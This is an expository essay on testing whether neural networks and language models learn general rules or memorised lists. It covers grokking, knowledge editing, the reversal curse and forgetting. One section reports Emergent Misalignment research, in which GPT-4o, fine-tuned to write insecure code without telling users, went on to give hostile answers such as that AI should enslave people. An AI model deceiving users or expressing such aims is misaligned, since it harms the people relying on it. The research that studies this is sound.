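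The networks that saw few structures could put new words into a familiar structure, so they hadn't memorised individual sentences, but they had memorised the structures as a list. Testing them only with new words in familiar structures would have made it look as if they had learned a rule.

Variety in the data had a similar effect in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). In some of its training sets, particular tokens always played particular roles in a pattern, and the test reversed these roles. Models trained on these sets failed the test when their vocabulary had 100 tokens, but still followed the pattern when it was larger. A larger vocabulary presumably made the pattern easier to learn than each token's role.

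### Rules adopted and abandoned

Suppose a network's answers follow a linear rule after 50,000 training steps and a hierarchical one after 300,000. The early answers are evidence about the network at 50,000 steps. They may also be evidence about the finished network, depending on what happened to the linear rule in later training.

If a model switches back and forth between the linear and hierarchical rules during training, it has not permanently lost either one. The last checkpoint may give hierarchical answers only because training stopped there, and another 2,000 steps might bring the linear ones back. The final test alone would then be misleading, and we would need results from earlier checkpoints to see the switching.

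A model can also retain a rule that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a rule that accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a stricter rule that also requires the brackets to nest properly. Only the first rule accepts the string ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but closes a bracket before opening one.

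Some networks followed neither rule on such strings. Of the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, 18 accepted every such string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would be right only about 75% of the time on the training data, yet these networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind. They must have used a more accurate method on familiar strings and the shortcut on unfamiliar ones.

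Many one-layer networks that ended up counting brackets seemed to use the same shortcut earlier in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism left over from early training that the network has learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up counting, which fits this explanation because weight decay tends to remove mechanisms that no longer help. But the researchers inferred the circuit from the networks' answers and didn't isolate it.

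Networks can also reach similar results through different stages of training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks on modular addition from 40 random seeds and used summary statistics of the weights to divide training into states. All the runs ended in the same state, but some passed through extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. Small changes that stabilised training greatly reduced the delay. The states are based on weight statistics and don't identify rules, so the experiment doesn't show that every network computed its sums in the same way. But since some runs reached the final state without the extra ones, it is risky to treat each stage of a network's training as part of its final ability.

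A rule the model abandoned during training is therefore a good reason to run another test, but weak evidence that the finished model still uses the rule. An investigator who saw the bracket shortcut at an early checkpoint would know to try strings that begin with an opening bracket but contain an error later, a test that someone with only the finished model might not think of.

### Rivals that give the same answers

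A diagnostic sentence can only distinguish between rules that give different answers for it. If a network correctly produces "Will the walrus that can swim laugh?", it isn't simply moving the first auxiliary. But it could be following a patched version of the linear rule that moves the first auxiliary unless "that" or "who" comes before it, and otherwise moves the second. This rule gives the right answer for all three statements in the table above, and for every kind of sentence in the artificial language of McCoy, Frank and Linzen.

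The patched rule and the hierarchical rule give the same output for every sentence in that language, but they differ on some English sentences. For "The walrus that can chase the seal that does bark will laugh", the patched rule moves "does" and the hierarchical rule moves "will". A tester could try this sentence, but a critic could then add another patch. Each test removes some rival rules and leaves those that fit the answers so far, including any that would give the same answers on every possible input.

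Evidence from inside a network might also help show which rule it has adopted. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for attention heads that picked out badly nested positions in familiar strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested test strings. The head was a useful sign of the nesting rule, but it did not always help carry out the rule. When the researchers made all heads attend evenly to every position, networks with one type of nesting head got worse at rejecting these strings, while networks with another type got better.

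The networks' answers don't always follow a rule consistently. On the test strings, only 66 of the 270 networks followed the counting rule without exception, and only three did so for the nesting rule. Saying that many of the others have learned a rule is at best an approximation.

### Natural text and larger models

More recent experiments have used more natural text, though their models are still small. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained models with the GPT-2-small architecture on Wikipedia articles. They removed sentences that help show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, such as those with another noun between the subject and verb. Some models trained first on text half of which contained such evidence, and then on English without it, while others trained only on text without it.

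When both stages were in English, the evidence raised accuracy on a test of English agreement from 56.0% to 61.5%, where chance is 50%. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. Even from English to English, the benefit did not carry over when the same words had different token numbers in the two stages. The models' knowledge of agreement therefore seems tied to particular tokens, which we would not expect if they had learned an abstract rule about subjects and verbs. But 50 million tokens of training text may have been too few for them to connect the new tokens to what they already knew.

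In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, transformers trained on about as much text as a child encounters partly learned the generalisations that interested Chomsky, including question formation. They needed more data than children do. Adding biases modelled on human cognition improved their grammar overall but not their results on tests of these generalisations.

Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold at larger scale. To repeat the experiment on a leading model, a developer would have to find and remove the revealing sentences from trillions of words and then retrain the model. An ordinary large model has read many such sentences, so forming the walrus question correctly doesn't show which rule it would have chosen without them. Researchers can instead fine-tune a finished model on new ambiguous data, but its choice will then reflect what it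 learned in pretraining as well as the network's design.

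## How a single lesson or edit spreads to other cases

Davies's revision test involves changing one thing a speaker knows and checking which other answers change with it. Researchers can run this test on a language model by fine-tuning it or rewriting some of its weights. They can also calculate roughly how far a small lesson will spread.

### The effect of one training step

A training step on an example x moves the weights by −η∇L(x). To estimate what this does to the loss on another example, x′, we multiply each weight's change by the slope of the loss on x′ for that weight, and add up the products:

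change in L(x′) ≈ ∇L(x′) · (θ_new − θ_old) = −η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so learning x also lowers the loss on x′. If they point in opposing directions, learning x makes the model worse at x′. If they involve separate weights, the product is zero. The formula is accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights do.

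Suppose a teacher wants the finished doubling machines to triple their inputs instead, but offers only one lesson, that 3 now gives 9. The table shows how much one training step, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises each machine's outputs. It also includes a third machine, a list with one extra weight that it adds to every answer.

| | Rise for 3 | Rise for 5 | Rise for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
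| List | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| List with a shared weight | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For the rule machine, the slope is −9 for the lesson on 3 and −25 for the untaught case, where 5 should give 15. The formula therefore predicts that the loss on 5 will fall by 0.01 × 9 × 25 = 2.25, and it actually falls by 2.15. The prediction depends on scoring 5 against its new answer. Against the old answer, 10, the slope is zero because the machine already gave 10, so the formula predicts no change in the loss even though the output changes.

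A large effect shows that the two cases depend on some of the same weights, but not that they share a rule, since the lesson also spreads in the third machine, which stores every double separately. The rule machine can be distinguished by its answers, which rise in proportion to the digit, as tripling requires. In the third machine, the shared weight raises all the untaught answers equally. Similarly, teaching a language model one fact might make all its answers shorter or more confident. To rule out a general change like this, an experimenter has to test cases outside the proposed rule as well as inside it.

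### A new verb in two constructions

English speakers can say either "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna" or "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat". Linguists call these the prepositional and double-object constructions. Many verbs allow both, but some, such as "say", don't, and few people would accept "They said me hello". A learner who hears a new verb in one construction has to guess whether it also works in the other.

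Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, studied this problem in small transformers trained on about 4 million words of speech to children. They added an invented verb, "pilked", as a new token with a random vector. They then trained each model on the verb in one construction, with a sentence of context before it, updating only the new vector. Afterward, they measured the probability the model gave to natural sentences in the other construction with "pilked" as the verb. Because every other weight was frozen, anything that carried over had to come from what the network already did with verbs.

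The models gave the untaught construction a higher probability after learning the verb from a double-object sentence than after learning it from a prepositional one. Children as young as three show the same asymmetry when they produce new verbs. But the comparison between the models' scores uses different test sentences for the two constructions, 95 in one set and 160 in the other, and the prepositional ones may have been easier to predict from the start.

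Another result avoids this problem because the test sentences were the same after both lessons. The models gave "pilked" a higher probability in double-object sentences after a prepositional lesson than after a double-object one. Children had shown the same advantage in a comprehension experiment. A learner that stored each verb with the construction it was heard in should instead do better on these sentences after the double-object lesson.

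Misra and Kim also scored each sentence by how well it followed the usual English order, in which short, familiar items such as "her" precede long, new ones such as "a box with blocks". Lessons that followed this order carried over better, and the item immediately after the verb had the larger effect. One explanation is that a learner who hears the prepositional construction where the double-object one would be more natural infers that the verb doesn't allow the double object. A simpler one is that a natural sentence moves the new verb's vector closer to those of ordinary verbs of giving.

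These results don't show that the models have a rule linking the constructions. The models may have learned mainly that "pilked" is a verb, which would raise its probability in many kinds of sentence. Because only a single vector was updated, they also couldn't store a separate entry for each construction. The models did show some evidence of more specific knowledge, since they distinguished real verbs that alternate from real verbs that don't, even when both had appeared in only one construction in training. But the researchers had chosen the models' design partly because it did well on that test. They don't claim that models and children generalise by the same mechanism.

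### Orbits and forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a law of force that also applies to other problems. Someone who knows only Kepler's ellipses can predict where a planet will be, but may not know how strongly the sun pulls on it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a transformer resembles. Their *inductive bias probe* starts from a proposed *world model*, which assigns every input to a state. For planets, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The experimenter invents many small tasks whose right answers depend only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each task, and compares each copy's answers across new inputs. If the network generalises from the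 proposed state, each copy should give the same answer to inputs in the same state, and should often give different answers to inputs in different states.

In a simpler case, a walker starts at one end of a line of five positions, and the network reads the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" lead to the same position. The experimenter randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each position and trains a copy of the network on 100 examples. If the copy gives different answers for these two routes, it isn't generalising by position. The experimenter also has to check that answers differ between positions, because a network that always answers 1 would give the same answer for both routes too.

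Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with a squared correlation above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned 100 copies on small tasks in which the answer was a linear function of the Newtonian state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

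A second experiment asked directly about force. By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. When a simple method that had access to the true state made the predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

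The experiment shows that the fine-tuned model's answers don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the model contains five laws. Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample, but the formulas may be weak evidence for this. A program that searches for a formula will return one even when the answers are mostly noise, and different samples of noise will give different formulas.

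Part of the failure may also come from the question, because the size of the force depends on the planet's mass, which no one could work out from the positions. Every star in the simulated systems was at least 500 times as heavy as any of its planets, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its orbit. The comparison method received the masses as part of the true state. The researchers eased the problem by including two points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal their masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, so this objection weakens the result but doesn't fully explain the failure.

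The researchers also gave a smaller test to three leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without telling the model that the numbers were forces. The models mostly failed to supply the missing forces, although they had surely read Newton's law many times, which suggests that a model able to state a law won't necessarily recognise where it applies.

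### Kepler's account or Newton's

A model that predicts orbits well but fails the probe may have learned no general rule for orbits, or a different rule from the one the probe tests for. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits and found evidence of two different rules, depending on how much of an orbit the network received as input.

Under Newton's laws, two successive positions are nearly enough to determine the next one:

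next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Because the acceleration comes from the force, a network that sees only the last two positions has to work out something like the force, whereas one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. To find out what the networks computed, the researchers tested how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from their internal activity. With two positions, the formula recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) but the measurements of the ellipse only moderately well (about 0.9). With a hundred positions, the reverse was true.

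The network with the longer context also made better predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the one whose method resembled Kepler's. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues think the original model failed partly because it never formed a good map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens whose vectors were initially unrelated, so it had to learn which positions were close together.

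A Keplerian network could fail the probe even if it had a compact and accurate account of orbits. The shape and timing of an orbit, together with the planet's position on it, determine the planet's velocity, but the conversion is complicated. A task that is simple in Newton's terms is therefore difficult in Kepler's, and a hundred examples may not be enough to learn it. Failing the probe is evidence against the claim that a model generalises from the Newtonian state, but it doesn't show that the model has only a list of cases.

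Results from the board game Othello also suggest caution. On the probe, a transformer trained to predict moves scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces, the one trained on moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on moves had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe missed. They also found that the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves, the part of the state needed to predict moves.

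### New cities on a shared map

The replies so far suggest that the network has a different account from the one tested. A network may also use the proposed state in its answers even though fine-tuning does not use it. Park (2026) found what looks like such a case in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

Park's model learned seven geometrical tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. It saw only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but after training, a map of the world was visible in its internal activity. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, taught them to the model through one task, and tested it on the others. If the model uses the map for all seven tasks, learning a new city's correct position through one task should help it with all the others.

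After lessons on angles, the model could use the new cities in all the tasks, but after lessons on distances it could use them only for distances. Combining distance lessons with lessons on a second task often gave worse results than the better of the two alone. Park also trained a formula to read the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities from the model's activity, then applied it to the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the lessons had included distances. A model that had the new cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their unusual location didn't cause the errors.

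Park concludes that a network can have a well-organised shared map when it answers and still not use that map when it learns. The evidence is correlational, and Park doesn't know why distances behave differently from the other tasks. But the experiment gives another reason why a lesson that doesn't spread is only weak evidence of a list. The lesson may have created a new entry alongside a shared state that still produces the older answers. If Park had tested only distances, the model would have seemed to keep separate lists for the seven tasks.

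### Facts that do not reverse

Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who her son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that language models often can't. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This could be because text about Tom Cruise is far more common than text about his mother. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

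A fair test of reversal needs a reversed statement that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". Every poodle is a dog, but a model that reversed this to "every dog is a poodle" would have overgeneralised. Similarly, the proper inverse of "mother of" is "child of".

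The gradient formula suggests why the lesson doesn't carry over to the reverse question. Learning to produce the mother's name after "Tom Cruise" changes weights that respond to "Tom Cruise", while answering the reverse question depends on weights that respond to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a similar proposal, that a model learning "A is B" doesn't update B's tokens because they aren't yet part of its input. This explanation is incomplete, because many models use the same vectors to read a word and to predict it, so learning to predict B does change B's vector. But that change makes B more likely as an answer, which doesn't necessarily help the model produce A when given B.

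Berglund and colleagues' models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference but didn't make it during training. Training a model to restore words hidden anywhere in a sentence also reduces the failure to reverse facts. This looks like evidence that models trained this way store one fact that they can use in both directions.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) doubt that models trained to answer reversed questions store each fact in a single reversible form. They compared two such training methods on four tests of reversal and found that models succeeded only when training made them predict the first name in the fact as well as the second, so the models had in effect practised the reverse question. The models' internal activity was also consistent with storing the two directions separately. This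 evidence suggests that the improved models learned each direction as a separate fact, although their answers match what a single reversible fact would produce. A more direct test would be to edit the fact in one direction only and then ask about it in the other.

### Rewriting a stored fact

In fine-tuning, gradient descent determines which weights change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose which weights to change. They first looked for where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activity at one point in the network at a time. The right answer tended to return when they restored certain middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

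Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in such a layer, W, as the store of key-value pairs, in which the value for a key k is Wk. It changes the matrix so that the tower's key, k\*, gives a new value, v\*. In a simplified version of the method, the value for any other key k′ then changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k′) / (k\* · k\*)

The last two factors measure how much the keys overlap, as in the calculation with the coffee phrases. The full method also accounts for which directions other keys commonly use, and so disturbs them less.

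In an example that Budding cites, a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. It could then say that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, even though nobody had told it about the walk. But that prompt names the tower and so activates the edited key. A question about what to see in Paris may not activate that key, so the model could still recommend the tower.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences systematically. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods they tested often failed to produce these further changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, as it had for reversed facts. The edits may have failed because the model stores siblings separately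 instead of working them out from its stored facts about parents. Or an edit may have produced the required words without putting the fact in a form that the rest of the network could use.

A successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the old fact, because edits elsewhere in the network can work about as well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that Meng and colleagues' method for locating a fact gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. An edit in one layer can override information from another layer without changing it there. If an edit carries over to ten paraphrases of a question, the edited layer can influence all ten answers, but those answers may have come from several different places before the edit.

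### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Some lessons spread much further than anyone intended. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave no such answers.

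The broad misconduct was apparently connected with deceiving the user. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code, but the broad misconduct didn't appear. This makes it unlikely that the misconduct came from general damage caused by heavy training on bad code.

Later work looked for an internal state behind the varied misconduct. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared a smaller model's activity during harmful and harmless answers, and took the average difference as a direction. Removing this direction greatly reduced misconduct, even in copies that had learned to misbehave from different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of activity associated with morally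 dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

This comes close to what Evans meant by a common cause. The same internal direction contributes to many responses, and experimenters can change those responses together by changing that direction. The character pattern also seems to have existed before the fine-tuning, which would explain how lessons about code could affect conversations about other subjects. If the lessons strengthened a pattern that already contributed to every kind of misconduct, they didn't need to teach each kind separately.

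The shared direction influences answers but does not determine each one. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions remained acceptable, so whatever the lessons strengthened only made misconduct more likely. It resembles the extra weight in the third doubling machine, which shifts every answer while the separate entries still supply the details.

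## Forgetting, relearning and the order of loss

Training a language model on a new task often makes it worse at an old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. Evans's argument suggests that answers that go wrong together may have depended on one state, so the pattern of forgetting is evidence about what the model had learned. But that state can survive after the model stops giving correct answers, just as a reader who no longer recognises a printed B may still know its sound. So an investigator has to find out whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped expressing it.

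Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has lost knowledge. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner can lose knowledge without any immediate change in its performance. They propose to measure forgetting by whether a learner's predictions stay consistent with one another as it learns. Because this measure is based on predictions, it would probably count knowledge as forgotten even if it remained in the model's weights but no longer affected its answers. Retraining the model can reveal such knowledge.

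### Savings in relearning

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the method in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, let time pass, and measured how long he needed to learn them again. *Savings* are the share of the original effort that he was spared:

savings = (original training − retraining) / original training

After a month, relearning still took him about a fifth less time than learning had. Such savings can reveal memories that tests of recall or recognition miss, as *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) also describes savings in animal experiments, where a trained response disappears and then returns faster than the animal first learned it, which suggests that the memory had not entirely gone.

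But faster relearning doesn't always mean that something survived. Suppose we retrain the finished doubling machine, the one with a single weight, to triple its inputs. Its weight moves from 2 to 3 and keeps no trace of doubling. If we then train it to double again, using only the digit 3, the weight comes within 0.1 of 2 after 25 steps. The untrained machine needed 32, so the formula gives savings of 22%. A machine that had learned to triple from the start, and had never doubled anything, would also need 25 steps, because its starting weight of 3 is closer to 2 than the untrained machine's weight of 0 is.

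The relearning model should therefore be compared with one that had the same later training but never learned the lost skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes such a comparison with speech models. "Adoptee" models learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad, and the researchers measured how quickly these models relearned the first. The researchers then swapped layers between the adoptees and models trained only on the later language to find which layers gave the adoptees their advantage.

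Without such a comparison, savings can be hard to interpret. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned a new visual task in each episode and retrained on the earlier ones. It needed less retraining each time it returned to a task. But from the third task onwards, new tasks also became easier to learn, so some of the savings may reflect a general improvement in learning.

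### Forgetting that practice reverses

Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a fine-tuned language model may keep an old ability but treat the prompt as an example of the task it was fine-tuned on. They tested this by translating prompts into languages rare in the fine-tuning data, which restored some of the reasoning ability that models had seemed to lose through fine-tuning on code. Translating a question doesn't teach a model to reason, so at least part of the ability must have survived.

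Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a more controlled test with invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

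To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, briefly fine-tuned each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of the last stage. This is better evidence of retention than ordinary savings, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The fine-tuning questions could not have supplied the facts being tested, so the model must have retained nearly all of them.

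Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They write a model's performance as the sum of its knowledge and its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. A product would fit their results better, since a model that has all the facts but can't apply them answers hardly any questions.

The result also shows how Evans's argument can mislead. The model's answers about 100,000 people failed almost at once and returned together after it practised on half of the questions. The answers did share a state, as the argument suggests, but that state was a way of answering questions. The model still had to learn each birthday separately because the birthdays were arbitrary. A list of separately learned facts can therefore fail as a group if they all depend on the same means of retrieval, like the cells in Davies's grid.

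It is less clear where in the network the damage occurs. Zheng and colleagues point to the bottom layers. When they froze these during the last stage, the model kept 44% accuracy on the old questions instead of 11%. Mixing in a fifth of the old data was more effective and kept accuracy at 77%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) instead describes the damage as shallow, affecting mainly the first few tokens of an answer, and says that retraining only the output layers can repair it. Both could be right if later layers can compensate for a change in earlier ones.

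### A prediction about losing a rule

In the cases so far, the model probably kept most of what it had learned. But Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network could lose a general rule and go back to relying on memorised answers without seeing any new examples. Their prediction came from a theory of grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues discovered.

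The theory treats the memorised answers and the general method as competing circuits in one network. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. A circuit can reduce the prediction loss by giving right answers a higher score, but this usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. When both circuits fit the training examples, gradient descent should strengthen the more efficient one at the other's expense. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

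Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose that to reach a certain score, the general circuit needs 600 units of squared weight however many examples there are, and the memorising circuit needs one unit per example. The general circuit is then more efficient with 3,000 examples, and the memorising circuit is more efficient with 300. They are equally efficient at 600 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

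The theory implies that a network that has already grokked should return to memorising if its training continues on fewer examples than the critical number. This is called *ungrokking*. Accuracy on the omitted examples should fall sharply around the critical number. The strength of the weight decay shouldn't affect how far accuracy finally falls, because neither circuit's efficiency depends on that strength.

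They tested this on addition modulo 113, using small transformers that had trained on all 12,769 pairs and answered them correctly. They then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%. With the largest, the networks still answered the omitted pairs correctly. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed these results. They also found this loss of accuracy on omitted examples, called ungrokking, in many of the nine other mathematical tasks they tried.

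Under the theory, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size could also end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 fresh networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each. At least six clearly ended in this state, and one of them settled at 83% accuracy on new pairs.

Interference from new material can't explain ungrokking, because the researchers only removed examples. Ungrokking also shows that a network can lose a general method after finding it. Nor can the networks have been relying on a memorized list of answers before the change. If they had been, weight decay would have eroded the entries for omitted pairs whatever the size of the subset, but with large subsets the networks kept answering those pairs correctly.

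The evidence is less decisive against the idea that networks drift at random among weight settings that fit their training data. More settings fit a smaller training set without generalising, so a drifting network might also lose its rule. But this account would still have to explain why the fall is sharp and why weight decay affects it so little.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since grokking can occur without weight decay, and they call the critical size an oversimplified concept. A fresh network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. So two networks given the same amount of data can rely on different circuits, depending on what they learned earlier.

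Testing an ungrokked network only on the pairs in its reduced training set would not reveal the change, because it gives the same answers as before, though now mainly from memory. Testing it on the omitted pairs does reveal the change, but not whether any trace of the rule remains. To check for a trace, an experimenter could restore the full training set and compare the network with one that had only ever memorised the same subset.

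### Training on random answers

Researchers can also try to remove a skill deliberately. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, turned a range of ordinary tests into choices between two answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the right answers to each test. Then they fine-tuned it again on the same questions, this time choosing the answer at random in every pass. They measured how much it forgot by

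forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50%)

where "before" means after the training on right answers. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75, and one that falls to 50%, the level of guessing, has a ratio of 1.

The model learned to give nearly random answers to the questions it trained on. Whether this spread to new questions depended on the test. The table shows accuracy on new questions after the random training, with two sizes of training set:

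| Test | What it asks | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Easier science questions | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 66% | 50% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 71% | 69% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 57% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61% | 79% |

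Zhang and colleagues conclude that forgetting tends to spread in tests of language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and much less in tests of common sense. The table supports this only loosely, since RTE and MultiNLI test nearly the same thing but gave different results. The researchers also stopped a run as soon as its accuracy on new questions dropped below 50%. A fluctuating score may dip below that level by chance, so some of the 50% results may reflect only a temporary low.

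On ARC Easy, training on 1,000 science questions left the model's answers to other science questions largely intact. The damage resembles the loss of entries from a list, but it doesn't show that the model originally stored its science answers one by one. The model could have kept its general way of answering and learned the trained questions as exceptions, like the rule user who treats BAK as a special case.

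Training the model on random answers to science questions left it good at other science questions but made it guess about whether one sentence follows from another. In general, how much it forgot depended more on the test used to measure it than on the test used to train it. Shared knowledge between tests doesn't explain this by itself, because random answers to science questions should then have damaged science first. The result makes more sense if some tests depend on a fragile link between what the model represents and the answer it gives, which almost any random training can break. The model also tended to forget more on tests where it had been less confident before this training.

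Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing skills inside the model. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell right answers from wrong ones. It worked about as well after the random training as before, even on tests where the model was now guessing, so the information needed to tell them apart was still present. However, the probe doesn't show that the model had ever used this information to answer, and it worked about equally well before any fine-tuning.

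### Whether loss reverses learning

The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in 1941 that people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain injury, lose speech sounds in the reverse order from that in which children acquire them. Children usually produce p and m, made with the lips, before k, made at the back of the mouth. Jakobson held that k depends on the earlier sounds, so a patient should lose it first. The general claim that loss reverses the order of acquisition is called the *regression hypothesis*.

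The evidence that people lose language in the reverse of the order they learned it is mixed. People with aphasia do tend to have more trouble with sounds that children learn late, but their difficulties with English word endings don't follow the order of acquisition in reverse. Their losses also differ with the site of the injury, whereas reversing a single order of development would give every patient the same order of loss. In Alzheimer's disease, words learned early in life tend to last longer, though these are often also the most common words. Many patients struggle to find names while their sentences remain largely grammatical. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, because children name things long before they master complicated sentences.

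Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten neural networks to classify one set of images and then another. The networks tended to remember the images from the first set that they had learned quickly and forget those they had learned slowly. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995. That figure was calculated from averages over groups of images, which hide the variation among individual images, so it exaggerates how well learning speed predicts whether any one image will be remembered.

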